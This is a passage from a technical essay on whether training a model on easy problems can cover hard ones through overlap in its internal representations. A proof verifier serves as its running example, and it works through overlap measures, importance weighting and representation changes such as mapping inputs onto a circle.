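# Can easy training data cover hard problems inside a model's representations?

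## Easy problems, hard problems and the space in which they are compared

Easy-to-hard generalization is the ability of a machine-learning model to solve hard problems after training only on easy ones. This ability matters in practice because models learn from labels, which are the right answers attached to training examples, and people can label easy problems far more cheaply and reliably than hard ones. They may be unable to label the hardest problems at all. This is part of the wider problem of scalable oversight, which is how to give a model a good training signal on work that people struggle to assess.

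A neural network first turns its input into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation, and then computes its answer from those numbers. An easy problem and a hard one may look almost nothing alike, but inputs that look very different can produce nearly the same numbers. If hard problems produce numbers that easy problems also produce, training on labeled easy problems might be enough for the network to solve the hard ones.

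### A verifier for worked solutions

A mathematical verifier is a model that reads a problem and a worked solution and classifies the solution as correct or incorrect. Its developers might train it on short school problems, where a teacher can mark a solution in a minute and a second teacher will agree, but want to use it on research-level proofs that run to dozens of steps.

Milder versions of this verifier exist. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained one on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems in five grades of difficulty, and used it to score candidate solutions at levels 4 and 5. The verifier in *Generative Verifiers* (2024) was trained on grade-school problems and tested on high-school competition problems. In both cases the researchers could check the verifier against known answers to the hard problems, which a mathematician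 with a new forty-step proof does not have.

First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on unpublished research problems, gives some idea of how much work it takes to label solutions to hard problems. To label 39 AI-written solutions of up to 12 pages each for *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 expert referees, assigned two or three to every solution, and held a two-day meeting at Harvard. An earlier batch had no formal grading, and according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organizers found some of the solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". A recurring complaint in the second batch was that the AI solutions worked through the routine steps in meticulous detail but rushed the hardest ones, sometimes with only an appeal to standard arguments. A verifier trained on school solutions gets little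 practice at catching this flaw.

Expert labels are also noisy. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which people who had or were pursuing a doctorate got as many as 40% of sufficiently specialized physics questions wrong, even though the questions had objective answers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a grading benchmark from the First Proof reports and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed, which implies that they disagreed on others. Some of the disagreement was mild, as when one referee asked for minor revisions to a solution to the first problem and the other found it essentially flawless.

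The supply of hard solutions is growing much faster than the supply of referees. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI published 722 AI-generated mathematics preprints on 6 October 2026, then withdrew three over a sign error and revised 14 more the next day. At First Proof's rate of two or three referees per solution, that release alone would require about 1,400 to 2,200 referee reports. OpenAI also supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the logic. This helps a great deal, but mathematicians still have to judge the assumptions and the value of the results.

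Today's verifiers are not yet good enough to do the labelling. NVIDIA entered a system in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad that used verifiers trained on proofs and collected 16 separate judgments on each candidate. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, report that these verifiers gave the six submitted proofs roughly 32 points out of 42, while the official graders gave them 30. The gap is small, but all of it came from Problems 3 and 6, on which the graders awarded one point each. A separate jury of models that the team ran afterwards made the same mistake, and averaging over more judgments will not remove an error that all the judges share. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tried 20 models as graders and still saw considerable room for improvement. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), frontier models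 missed critical errors in advanced proofs.

So the developers have good labels for short solutions and nothing reliable for long ones. Sun and colleagues assume that the human labels on their easy problems are high quality. For convenience, we can assume the same for the school verifier, so that any trouble comes from the move to hard problems.

### Inputs, representations and heads

The verifier's input x is the text of the problem and the solution. The network turns x into a vector φ(x), a list of numbers of fixed length. This vector is the representation, and the set of all possible vectors is the representation space. A function f, called the head, turns the vector into an answer, so the whole verifier is f(φ(x)).

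In practice φ is usually most of a large language model, and the head is tiny. Sun and colleagues added a head that outputs a single score to a pretrained model and trained the two together. In one set-up, Hase and colleagues froze the language model and used the easy labels to train only the head. They fed the model a question with one candidate answer, took the vector at the last token, and computed the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in that vector, with the weights making up the head.

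The head has no access to the text, so if a three-step solution and a forty-step proof produce the same vector, it gives them the same verdict, even if they should get different ones.

We can treat the easy and hard data as draws from two distributions, p_easy and p_hard. Only the easy data have labels. (In domain adaptation, the study of moving from labelled data of one kind to unlabelled data of another, the two distributions are called source and target.) The support of a distribution is the region where it puts probability, so the support of p_easy includes every solution that could turn up in the school pile, even if it isn't there yet. Input overlap holds when the support of p_easy contains the support of p_hard, so that anything that could turn up among the research proofs could also turn up among the school solutions. The reverse need not hold, so school solutions unlike any research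 proof do no harm. Representation overlap is the same condition on the vectors φ(x).

Containment alone is a weak requirement, since a probability of one in a trillion would satisfy it. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) uses a stricter condition, that the density of the easy data must be at least some fixed ε > 0 wherever hard inputs can occur.

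Covariate shift also assumes that the right answer to any given input stays the same when the distribution of inputs changes. For the verifier, this holds only if proofs in both piles are judged by the same standard. A schoolteacher may accept "by symmetry" as a step where a journal referee would want the argument written out. If the first pile is judged by the teacher's standard and the second by the referee's, the same text can be correct in the first and incorrect in the second.

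### Why the raw texts do not overlap

A forty-step proof has probability zero in a distribution of three-step solutions. Collecting a million more three-step solutions would not change that, because the distribution's support depends on what the source can produce, not on the sample size. Experiments on easy-to-hard training often create this gap deliberately. For GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Hase and colleagues counted problems with two or three reasoning steps as easy and those with six to eleven as hard, so the two supports do not overlap in number of steps.

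The number of steps is the most visible difference, but research proofs also differ from school solutions in vocabulary, notation, use of citations, sentence length and many smaller ways. Each difference makes overlap harder to satisfy. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, worked out how much harder. They consider studies that compare people who received a treatment with people who did not, where nobody assigned the treatment at random. Strict overlap requires that the probability that a person received the treatment, given everything on record about them, lie between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. The equivalent here is the probability that a solution picked at random from the combined easy and hard piles came from the hard pile, given the features of its text. Strict overlap requires that the features never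 make it nearly certain which pile the solution came from.

Their main result is that as the number of features grows, strict overlap forces the two groups to be nearly identical on the average feature, unless the features are highly correlated with one another. This is because a given η caps the total information that all the features together can carry about which group an item belongs to, and the cap does not rise with the number of features. No added feature can contribute a negative amount of information, so the average contribution has to shrink towards zero as features are added.

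Suppose the piles are of equal size, η is 0.1, and the features are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 features, the bound allows the two piles to differ by at most about 0.27 standard deviations on the average feature. With 10,000 features, the limit falls to about 0.027. Anyone who has seen both kinds of text would expect school solutions and research proofs to differ by more than that.

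The same paper also shows that, under strict overlap, no classifier can tell the two groups apart with accuracy above 1 − η, so any classifier's accuracy puts an upper limit on η. A program that only counts lines could probably separate school solutions from research proofs almost every time. If it is right in 99.9% of cases, η cannot exceed 0.001.

The verifier needs only half of this condition. Every hard solution must have an easy counterpart, but an easy solution without a hard counterpart is harmless. Requiring only this half helps less than one might hope, since many of D'Amour and colleagues' results can, as they note, be adapted to the one-sided case.

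The developers could drop the hard problems that fall outside the overlap, which statisticians call trimming. This leaves only a small share of the problems when the easy and hard ones are easy to tell apart. If a classifier separates them with 99% accuracy, at most a tenth of all the problems, easy and hard combined, can meet the standard of η = 0.1. Trimming would also discard the long and unfamiliar proofs, which are the ones the developers wanted a verifier for.

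Ignoring most of the features may also make the two piles overlap, but it makes covariate shift less plausible. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes this as a tension between two assumptions. Typically, as an analyst takes more features into account, it becomes more plausible that the groups are comparable once those features are equal, but less plausible that they overlap. The verifier faces much the same tradeoff. The full text of a solution determines whether it is correct, so covariate shift is believable on full texts, but the two piles of full texts don't overlap at all. If the developers keep only the number of equations per page, the piles may overlap, but the same count will go with valid proofs in one pile and invalid ones in the other.

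### What the lack of overlap costs

The standard way to estimate error on hard data from easy labels is importance weighting, which Johansson and colleagues trace to Shimodaira's work of 2000. Each easy example counts in proportion to how much more common it is among the hard data:

estimated hard error = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · ℓ(f(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ), where w(x) = p_hard(x) / p_easy(x)

Here n is the number of easy examples, yᵢ is the label of the i-th example, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. An input x appears in the easy data with frequency p_easy(x). Multiplying by the weight p_hard(x) / p_easy(x) cancels p_easy(x) and leaves p_hard(x), the frequency of x in the hard data. Under covariate shift, a verdict on x that is wrong in the easy data is also wrong in the hard data.

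Suppose solutions are either short or long. Short solutions make up 90% of the easy pile and 20% of the hard pile, and the verifier errs on 5% of short solutions and 30% of long ones. Its unweighted error on the easy pile is therefore 7.5%, and its true error on the hard pile is 25%. The first line below is the weighted estimate from this easy pile, and the second is the estimate from an easy pile with no long solutions.

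0.9 × (0.2/0.9) × 0.05 + 0.1 × (0.8/0.1) × 0.30 = 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25

1.0 × (0.2/1.0) × 0.05 = 0.01

The estimate is exactly right when there is overlap. Without overlap, the formula still gives a reassuring estimate, but that estimate doesn't depend on how well the verifier judges long solutions. It would be 1% whether the verifier judged every long solution correctly, which would make the true hard error 1%, or judged every one incorrectly, which would make it 81%.

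A very small overlap is only a little better. If one easy solution in a thousand is long, the weight on long solutions is 800, and a sample of 1,000 easy examples will contain about one long solution. The estimate will be near 1% if the verifier judges that solution correctly and near 81% if it doesn't. Johansson and colleagues point out more generally that these estimates have high variance when ε is small, and that the method does not apply without modification when no ε above zero exists.

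Reweighting the easy data cannot provide evidence about a region where those data never fall. When the data are described as raw text, that region contains practically every research proof, so any guarantee about the verifier requires an additional assumption or a different description of the data.

D'Amour and colleagues point towards a different description. If some summary of the features contains everything the outcome depends on, only the summaries need to overlap, which is often a weaker requirement. For the verifier, an ideal summary would record whether each step follows from the ones before it and leave out length, vocabulary and subject. A valid three-step solution and a valid forty-step proof would then have similar summaries. Nobody knows how to write down such a summary, but a trained network computes some summary of every text it reads. Language models trained on easy problems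 often do well on harder ones, which is at least compatible with their computing a summary of this kind. However, covariate shift can hold for the texts and fail for the vectors a network computes from them. Could easy and hard problems that share nothing as texts overlap once the model has processed them, and would that be enough to get the hard ones right?

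## What counts as overlap

The answer depends partly on what "overlap" means. So far it has meant containment, which requires that easy problems can produce every vector that hard problems can. Researchers also test for three other conditions: that the easy and hard vectors have equal densities, that no classifier can tell them apart, and that the hard vectors lie in the convex hull of the easy ones. One condition holds without another often enough that evidence for the first can be worthless as evidence for the second.

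### Four conditions that come apart

Let z be the vector φ(x). Containment holds when p_easy(z) > 0 wherever p_hard(z) > 0. Suppose the verifier's vectors fall into ten well-separated clusters, with school solutions spread evenly over all ten and research proofs in only one. Containment then holds, because a tenth of the labeled school solutions fall in the same cluster as the research proofs.

The densities in this example are far from equal. Researchers call a representation domain-invariant if p_easy(z) = p_hard(z) for every z, which is a much stronger condition than containment. *Adversarial Support Alignment* (2022) notes that equal distributions always have equal supports, but distributions with equal supports can still differ. Johansson and colleagues conclude that overlapping support is enough for moving from labelled to unlabelled data, without equal densities. This assumes that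 the right answer for a given vector is the same in both piles.

A classifier could also tell the two piles apart. If it labels everything in the shared cluster "research proof" and everything else "school solution", it will be right about all of the proofs and nine tenths of the school solutions, or 95% of the time when the piles are the same size. Strict two-sided overlap fails here only because nine clusters contain school solutions and no proofs, which doesn't harm the verifier. A successful classifier therefore doesn't show that containment fails.

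An unsuccessful classifier doesn't show that containment holds, either. If the classifier could be any function, it would beat chance whenever the densities differed, so its failure would imply equal densities, but real classifiers are more limited. Suppose each vector has two numbers, the easy vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in equal shares, and the hard vectors are (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in equal shares. The two piles have no vector in common, so containment fails. But each number is 1 half the time in both piles, so a classifier that uses only one of the numbers gets exactly 50%, while one that multiplies them gets 100%.

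The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. If the easy vectors form a ring and the hard vectors sit at its centre, every hard vector is in the easy vectors' hull, but none has an easy vector nearby.

Conversely, the hull condition can fail while the other three hold perfectly. If both piles come from the same distribution on a circle, any new point on the circle lies outside the hull of the points collected so far. The hull depends on the particular sample, even though the distribution's support is fixed. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses a similar two-dimensional picture to show that even ordinary test data can fall outside the hull.

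### Two measures that rank the same problems differently

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a common measure of how far two distributions are from being equal. It is the largest gap between the average value of a function g on one distribution and its average value on the other, where g ranges over a set of smooth functions of limited size. A kernel k(z, z′), which scores the similarity of two vectors, determines that set. A popular choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²), whose bandwidth σ sets how far apart two vectors can be and still count as similar. The squared MMD then has a simple form:

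MMD² = (average similarity of two easy vectors) + (average similarity of two hard vectors) − 2 × (average similarity of an easy vector and a hard one)

*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) explains that MMD is a true distance for kernels called characteristic, so it is zero only if the distributions are equal. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic. Researchers estimate MMD by averaging over pairs of vectors in their samples. Including the pairing of each vector with itself biases the estimate, but it still converges on the right value. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the unbiased version, which leaves those pairs out.

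Since containment doesn't require equal densities, Johansson and colleagues propose a different measure, the support sufficiency divergence, on which they also build a bound on hard error. With easy data first and hard data second, it is

d_ε = ∫ max(p_hard(z) − p_easy(z), 0) · 1[p_easy(z) < ε] dz

The factor 1[…] is 1 where the condition in brackets holds and 0 elsewhere, so the integral covers only the places where the density of easy data is below ε. There it adds up the amount by which the hard density exceeds the easy one. The result lies between 0 and 1. It isn't symmetric, because easy data without hard counterparts add nothing.

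The two measures rank a pair of problems differently. The easy data cover all of the hard data in Problem A but leave a significant part uncovered in Problem B. MMD with a Gaussian kernel is nevertheless smaller in B, which would make B look like the better case for transfer. The support sufficiency divergence, with ε = 0.2, is 0 in A and 0.33 in B.

Johansson and colleagues draw their densities as curves, but a simplified version with three positions on a line gives the same result and can be worked out by hand. The entries are probabilities instead of densities.

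| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified A, easy | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Simplified A, hard | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Simplified B, easy | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Simplified B, hard | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With σ = 1, MMD is about 0.84 in A and 0.20 in B. With ε = 0.2, the support divergence is 0 in A because no position has both scarce easy data and more hard data than easy data. It is 1/3 in B because position 1 has a third of the hard data and no easy data.

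Most of the MMD in A comes from harmless easy data at positions 0 and 1 that match no hard problem. In B, the uncovered hard vectors have easy neighbours on both sides that are similar to them under the kernel. A wider kernel makes this worse. With σ = 3, MMD in B falls to about 0.03, although a third of the hard data is still uncovered.

MMD has some merit here. If the right answer changes smoothly along the line, labels at positions 0 and 2 may be quite informative about position 1. The support divergence doesn't reflect this, and a vector just outside the easy data adds as much to it as one far away.

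The divergence also depends heavily on ε. In simplified A, raising ε from 0.2 to 0.3 moves the divergence from 0 to 0.75. In real representations, density depends on the units. Doubling every number in a 512-number vector divides the density by 2⁵¹². Halving the head's weights then keeps the model's answers the same, but the result for a fixed ε is completely different, so a threshold of 0.2 means little on its own.

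### The dispute over convex hulls

People often say that neural networks only interpolate, meaning that they do well between their training examples and badly beyond them. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) took this claim literally, defining interpolation as prediction inside the convex hull of the training data and extrapolation as prediction outside it. They argued that above about 100 dimensions, interpolation almost never happens.

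The argument starts from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 about points spread uniformly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls in the convex hull of N earlier ones goes to 1 if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is smaller. At d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points, though this is only a rough guide because the theorem describes the limit of large d.

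The dimension that matters is that of the smallest flat subspace containing all the data, even if the data vary in only a few ways. Balestriero and colleagues simulated an extreme case, a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions, and found that the number of samples needed grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve bent through. When the data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding more dimensions around it made no difference.

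They also tested the idea that networks interpolate in representation space. They fed images to ResNet18, a network that turns each image into 512 numbers, and chose 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random. Using only the chosen numbers, they counted how many test images fell in the hull of the training images. The table gives the percentages for a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and CIFAR of small photographs.

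| Test images in the hull | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Training the network didn't reliably increase the share of test images inside the hull. With 30 numbers per image, the share for MNIST rose from 0% in an untrained ResNet18 to 14% in the pretrained one, but the share for ImageNet fell from 3% to 1%. A random linear projection of the ImageNet pixels put 22% inside the hull.

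These were ordinary test images from the same collections as the training images. The other three conditions held about as well as they ever do, yet the hull condition failed. So if the verifier's developers found that research proofs lie outside the hull of their school solutions, they would learn almost nothing, because a new batch of school solutions would probably lie outside it too.

Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, agree that image classifiers extrapolate. They found every test image outside the hull, even in the 64-number last hidden layer of a trained network. But the images weren't far outside. For CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of CIFAR, the distances ranged from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter. Yousefzadeh and Mollick also moved each CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest point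 on the hull. Accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%, when it should have risen if being in the hull made an image easy to classify. The moved images looked vague and ambiguous to people as well.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects to the choice of space, because the same test points can be inside the hull of the training data in one space and outside it in another. In his example, two neurons respond most strongly at different places along a line. If the test points lie between two training points on that line, they are all in the hull. Plotting one neuron's activity against the other's bends the line into a curve. The hull is then the straight segment between the two training points, and all the test points lie off it.

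He then looked for such a line, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, in real networks. He trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and passed the 128 activations of their last hidden layer through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and reconstructs it. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy. In those compressed spaces, nearly all test images fell in the hull.

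That is less impressive than it sounds, because points easily land in a hull in so few dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues found 90% or more of test images inside the hull when they used ten numbers per image. They also warned that compression can create a false appearance of interpolation. To check this, they used eight popular methods to reduce the corners of a high-dimensional cube to two dimensions. No corner of the cube lies in the hull of the others, but all eight methods lost that information.

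Bonnasse-Gahot's more useful result comes from the 16-number version, where about half of the test images fell in the hull, so he could compare images inside and outside it. Distance to the nearest training example predicted the classifier's correctness much better than hull membership did. The classifier usually did well on images outside the hull but close to training data, and worse on images inside it but far from training data. The networks were small, and the simpler ones trained on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly, did not follow this pattern under some measures of distance.

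If interpolation means staying in the hull, the claim that models only interpolate is false for almost any high-dimensional test. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) instead defines interpolation as staying within the support of the training distribution, and by that definition ordinary test data always count as interpolation. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both sides are probably right, since most predictions are close to interpolation along the curved surface on which the data lie but are extrapolation by the hull definition. The hull result shows that hull membership is a poor guide to accuracy, but not that models do well far from their training data. The verifier would have to do well there if research proofs remain unlike school solutions inside the network.

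### Surrounded by training data, but uncovered

A claim that easy and hard problems overlap is incomplete unless it specifies the layer. School solutions and research proofs barely overlap at the input, but they may overlap completely at the verifier's final output, a single score between 0 and 1, even if half the scores are wrong. The answer can change from layer to layer between the input and the output.

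Within one layer, the measured overlap also depends on how many dimensions the researcher keeps, as the fall from 90% to 1% on ImageNet shows. It depends on sample size too, because more points enlarge the hull and fill gaps between known examples. Finally, it depends on a choice of distance. Two different texts will rarely produce the same 512 numbers, so the researcher has to choose a radius within which vectors count as the same. For MMD, the corresponding choice is the bandwidth, and *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) uses a common default, the median distance between all pairs of observations.

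The direction in which a point lies outside the hull also matters. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) distinguishes points outside the hull but in the same flat subspace as the training data from points outside that subspace. Points outside the subspace vary in a way the training data never did, and they are even more likely to be out of distribution.

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a post by a former researcher on neural models of vision, imagines a network that trains on forks with three and five tines, seen from many angles and in many kinds of light, and then has to recognize a fork with four. The post compares this case to a lake, because training data surround it but none are close on the dimension that matters, the number of tines. A fork with two or six tines is more like a bay, because training data surround it on most dimensions but lie only to one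 side of it in number of tines. The network is quite likely to get such a fork wrong, even though the material, shape, angle and lighting are all familiar.

The same problem could affect the verifier. Inside the network, school solutions might cover the full range of lengths, topics and notations found in research proofs, but include nothing like a proof that is careful everywhere except at its hardest step.

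Overall measures of distance are poor at detecting a large shift in a single dimension. Suppose a representation has 512 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard data match the easy data on 511 of them but have a mean six standard deviations away on the last. The typical distance between two easy vectors is about 32, and between an easy vector and a hard one about 32.6, less than 2% more. The average Gaussian similarity, with a bandwidth of 32, also falls by less than 2%. Yet a classifier that used only the last number would correctly label vectors as easy or hard 99.9% of the time.

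Whether that last number matters depends on what it tracks. If it tracks the subject of the proof, the right verdict doesn't depend on it, and a head can ignore it without losing accuracy. If it tracks whether the hardest step has a justification, the verifier has no relevant labels where they are most needed. The unlabelled vectors look the same in both cases, so the developers can't use MMD or the support divergence to tell which case they are in.

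### Similarity in gradient features

One way to choose a distance is to ask how much training on one example changes the model's output on another. Write F(x) for the output of the whole network. Its gradient ∇F(x) records how the output on x would respond to a small change in each of the network's weights. The gradient kernel K(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients at two inputs, and it is large when the same changes in the weights move both outputs. In 2020 Pedro Domingos showed that for a network trained by gradient descent in very small steps,

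F(x) after training = F(x) before training − (1/N) Σₙ ∫ K_t(x, xₙ) · sₙ(t) dt

where the integral runs over training time t, K_t is the kernel at that time, and sₙ(t) is the slope of the loss on training example n with respect to the network's output. Each easy example thus changes the answer on x in proportion to the kernel between them. If a hard proof had a kernel value of zero with every school solution throughout training, training would leave the verifier's output on it unchanged. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) draws the general lesson that networks should do well near their training data in this sense and have no reason to do well far from them.

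*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to optimizers used in practice, with a small error term, and tests what it implies. In one experiment, a network had to tell points on a circle from points in a slightly smaller disk. A point's 100 nearest neighbours by ordinary distance came from both classes, but its 100 nearest by the gradient kernel came increasingly from its own class as training went on. So two inputs can be close in ordinary distance and far apart in gradient features, or the reverse.

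They also built a small example of an uncovered direction. A network with six neurons learned the line y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. When all six neurons switched on somewhere in that range, the test error fell steadily. When one neuron switched on only above 2, it received no training but still added an untrained term to the answer on larger test inputs, and the test error stayed higher. The researchers could detect the problem by comparing the number of independent gradient directions in the training data with the number in the training and test data combined.

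Guo and colleagues' closest parallel to easy-to-hard transfer uses a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on printed ones. The network was relatively accurate on printed 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 but poor on 6, 7 and 9. They report that it tended to be more accurate on digits whose printed and handwritten forms had more similar gradient features. Similarity was uniformly low between handwritten digits and five letters the network had never seen.

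This is suggestive, but the researchers used only ten printed images per digit and give no correlation coefficient. Part of the relationship may also hold by construction, since a printed 7 that the network misclassifies as a 1 will probably have gradients like those of a 1. The researchers also had to know which printed images were 7s to compare them with handwritten 7s. The verifier's developers could compute the gradient similarity between a research proof and every school solution without new labels, but they would need to know the proof's correct verdict to check whether it resembles the solutions that share that verdict.

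## How a change of representation can bring unfamiliar inputs within reach

A small experiment with the sine function shows how much difference a representation can make. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a neural network to compute sin(x) from examples with x between −π and π, then tested it with x between π and 3π. When the input was x itself, the error was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside it. Each percentage is the average error divided by the average size of the right answer, so a network that always answered zero would score 100%.

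The researchers then trained an identical network on φ(x) = (sin x, cos x). Its error was again 0.3% inside the training range, and it was also 0.3% outside.

The pair (sin x, cos x) is a point on a circle of radius 1. The point goes round the circle once as x runs from −π to π, and again as x runs from π to 3π. The two ranges share only π on the number line, but they map to the same points on the circle, so labels from the first range also cover the second.

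This example favors the method because the first number in the representation is already the answer. In another experiment without this flaw, the team assigned each position in a repeating cycle one of 256 labels at random and trained networks to predict the label from the position. When they encoded each position as a point on a circle with the right period, the average error on positions beyond the training range was at most about 0.2%. With the other encodings they tried, including standard ones for language models, the average error ranged from about 5.5% to 99%, compared with 99.6% for random guessing.

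The easy points also have to cover the circle. If the training range for the sine had been 0 to π, they would have covered only one half, and inputs between π and 2π would have landed on the other.

Aguilar and colleagues also tried two pretrained models: TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables, and TimesFM, which forecasts time series. They left the weights of both unchanged and varied only the form of the input.

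| Error outside the training range | Raw x | (sin x, cos x) |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |

TimesFM did fairly well without the circle, probably because pretraining had already biased it towards periodic patterns. So pretraining can sometimes substitute for a hand-made map.

### Overlap from nothing requires merging

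A map φ is injective if different inputs always get different vectors. An injective map cannot make disjoint supports overlap:

Suppose φ maps an easy input a and a hard input b to the same vector z. Since φ is injective, a = b, so the two supports already shared an input.

If easy and hard inputs don't already overlap, a representation can therefore make them overlap exactly only by merging them, which means giving an easy input and a hard one the same vector, and so the same answer. This is harmless if both have the same right answer, as x and x + 2π do for the sine. For the function y = x, the same circle would merge inputs with different right answers, and no head could answer them all correctly.

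An injective map can still bring points closer together. For example, φ(x) = (sin x, cos x, 0.001x) turns the circle into a spring. The third coordinate is different for every x, so no two inputs share a vector and the supports remain disjoint. But x and x + 2π are about 0.006 apart, on a spring 2 units across, so a head whose output changes little over that distance will give them nearly the same answer. This case is more realistic for a language model, since different texts rarely get identical vectors. The result also depends on the head, because a head that puts a large weight on the third coordinate can still give the two inputs very different answers.

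Aguilar and colleagues tested a similar idea on medical images. They trained a network to recognize tumours in stained lymph-node tissue from three hospitals and measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random tumour image above a random normal one. The AUC was about 0.998 on images from those hospitals but 0.754 on images from another hospital, where the staining differed. They then used a physical model of how dye absorbs light to recolour every image as if one laboratory had stained them all. This reduced the distance between the new hospital's colours and the training colours from 3.0 to 0.4 standard deviations and raised the AUC to 0.984. The recolouring brings together images that differ in staining, which has no bearing on whether the tissue contains a tumour. A random colour change of the same mathematical form lowered the AUC to 0.631, so moving the colours is not enough by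 itself.

### Good answers without overlap

A logarithm is injective, so it cannot create overlap, but it can help by making the test range narrower relative to the training range. In a second experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained on noisy samples of x² with x between 1 and 2 and tested on x between 2 and 10, a range eight times as wide. On a logarithmic scale, the training range runs from 0 to 0.69 and the test range from 0.69 to 2.30, so the test range is only 2.3 times as wide, though the two ranges still share only an endpoint.

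Taking logarithms of both x and the answer also turns the curve into a straight line, since log(x²) = 2 log x. A linear fit to the logarithms had an error of 3.2% on the test range. A neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%, hardly better than the 85.1% it had on the raw numbers. TabPFN failed as well, because it keeps its predictions within the range of answers in its training data.

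The same thing happened with real planets. Kepler's third law gives the length of a planet's year from the size of its orbit and the mass of its star, and it also becomes a straight line when its quantities are expressed as logarithms. The team fitted models to 1,881 planets that orbit close to their stars and tested them on 481 that orbit farther out. Given the same inputs, the linear fit had an error of 3.8% and the network had an error of 60.9%.

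So easy and hard vectors don't strictly have to overlap, because a head can be right in a region without labels if the way it extrapolates happens to match the truth. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews how networks extrapolate. The function computed by a network of ReLU units, the most familiar kind, is made of flat pieces, and the outermost piece extends forever, so the network can continue a straight line but not a curve. The tanh units in the sine experiment level off instead. How the head extrapolates matters much less when easy and hard vectors overlap.

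### What the training data cannot reveal

Mapping inputs onto a circle is right for the sine, but someone had to choose that mapping. Over the training range, a certain polynomial of degree 9 stays within about 1.1% of the sine. At x = 3π, the sine is zero and the polynomial is about 796. A researcher who sees only the training range has to decide which of the two functions to extend beyond it.

Proposition 1 of Aguilar and colleagues puts a limit on how well any method can make this choice. Suppose two candidate functions differ by ε on the training range (in root mean square), and the researcher has n examples whose labels carry random noise with standard deviation σ. Any method of choosing between the candidates will, for at least one of them, pick correctly with probability no higher than

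Φ( √n · ε / 2σ )

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and 100 examples, the limit is Φ(0.5), or about 69%. With 10,000 examples it is Φ(5), which is practically 1, so enough data can settle the matter if the candidates differ at all. If they agree exactly on the training range, ε is zero and the limit stays at 50% however many examples arrive.

This last case could easily arise with the verifier. One rule accepts a proof if every step follows from the ones before it, and another checks only the first ten steps. Both rules give the same result for every three-step solution, so even a million such solutions cannot distinguish them.

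The proposition doesn't explain the sine experiment, as Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge. Their data had no noise, so the small difference between the sine and the polynomial was detectable in principle. The standard method, cross-validation, scores each candidate map on randomly held-out training examples. It chose the circle in only about 81% of 300 trials and a polynomial in the rest. The wrong map can even fit the training data better. In a related test, a circle whose frequency was off by 10% had half the error of the correct circle inside the training range but about 30 times its error outside.

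The researchers got better results when they held out the edge of the data and scored the maps on that strip, just beyond the examples used for fitting. They then chose the circle every time. The verifier's developers could similarly train on two- and three-step solutions and choose between representations using five-step ones, which a teacher can still mark. This would help only if the wrong candidates already made errors on five-step solutions, while the rule that can check ten-step solutions passed.

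Training also does not reliably find the right map when the network is free to learn it. In the experiment with repeating labels, one encoding let the network learn its own frequencies, so it could have matched the correct circle, but it did not do so reliably. Rocha and colleagues go further, arguing that a model generalizes beyond its training data only if its computation has the same structure as the process that produced the data, and that every known repair works because a person built that structure in. Some networks trained on small puzzles come closer to learning this structure without having it built in.

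### Long problems made of familiar steps

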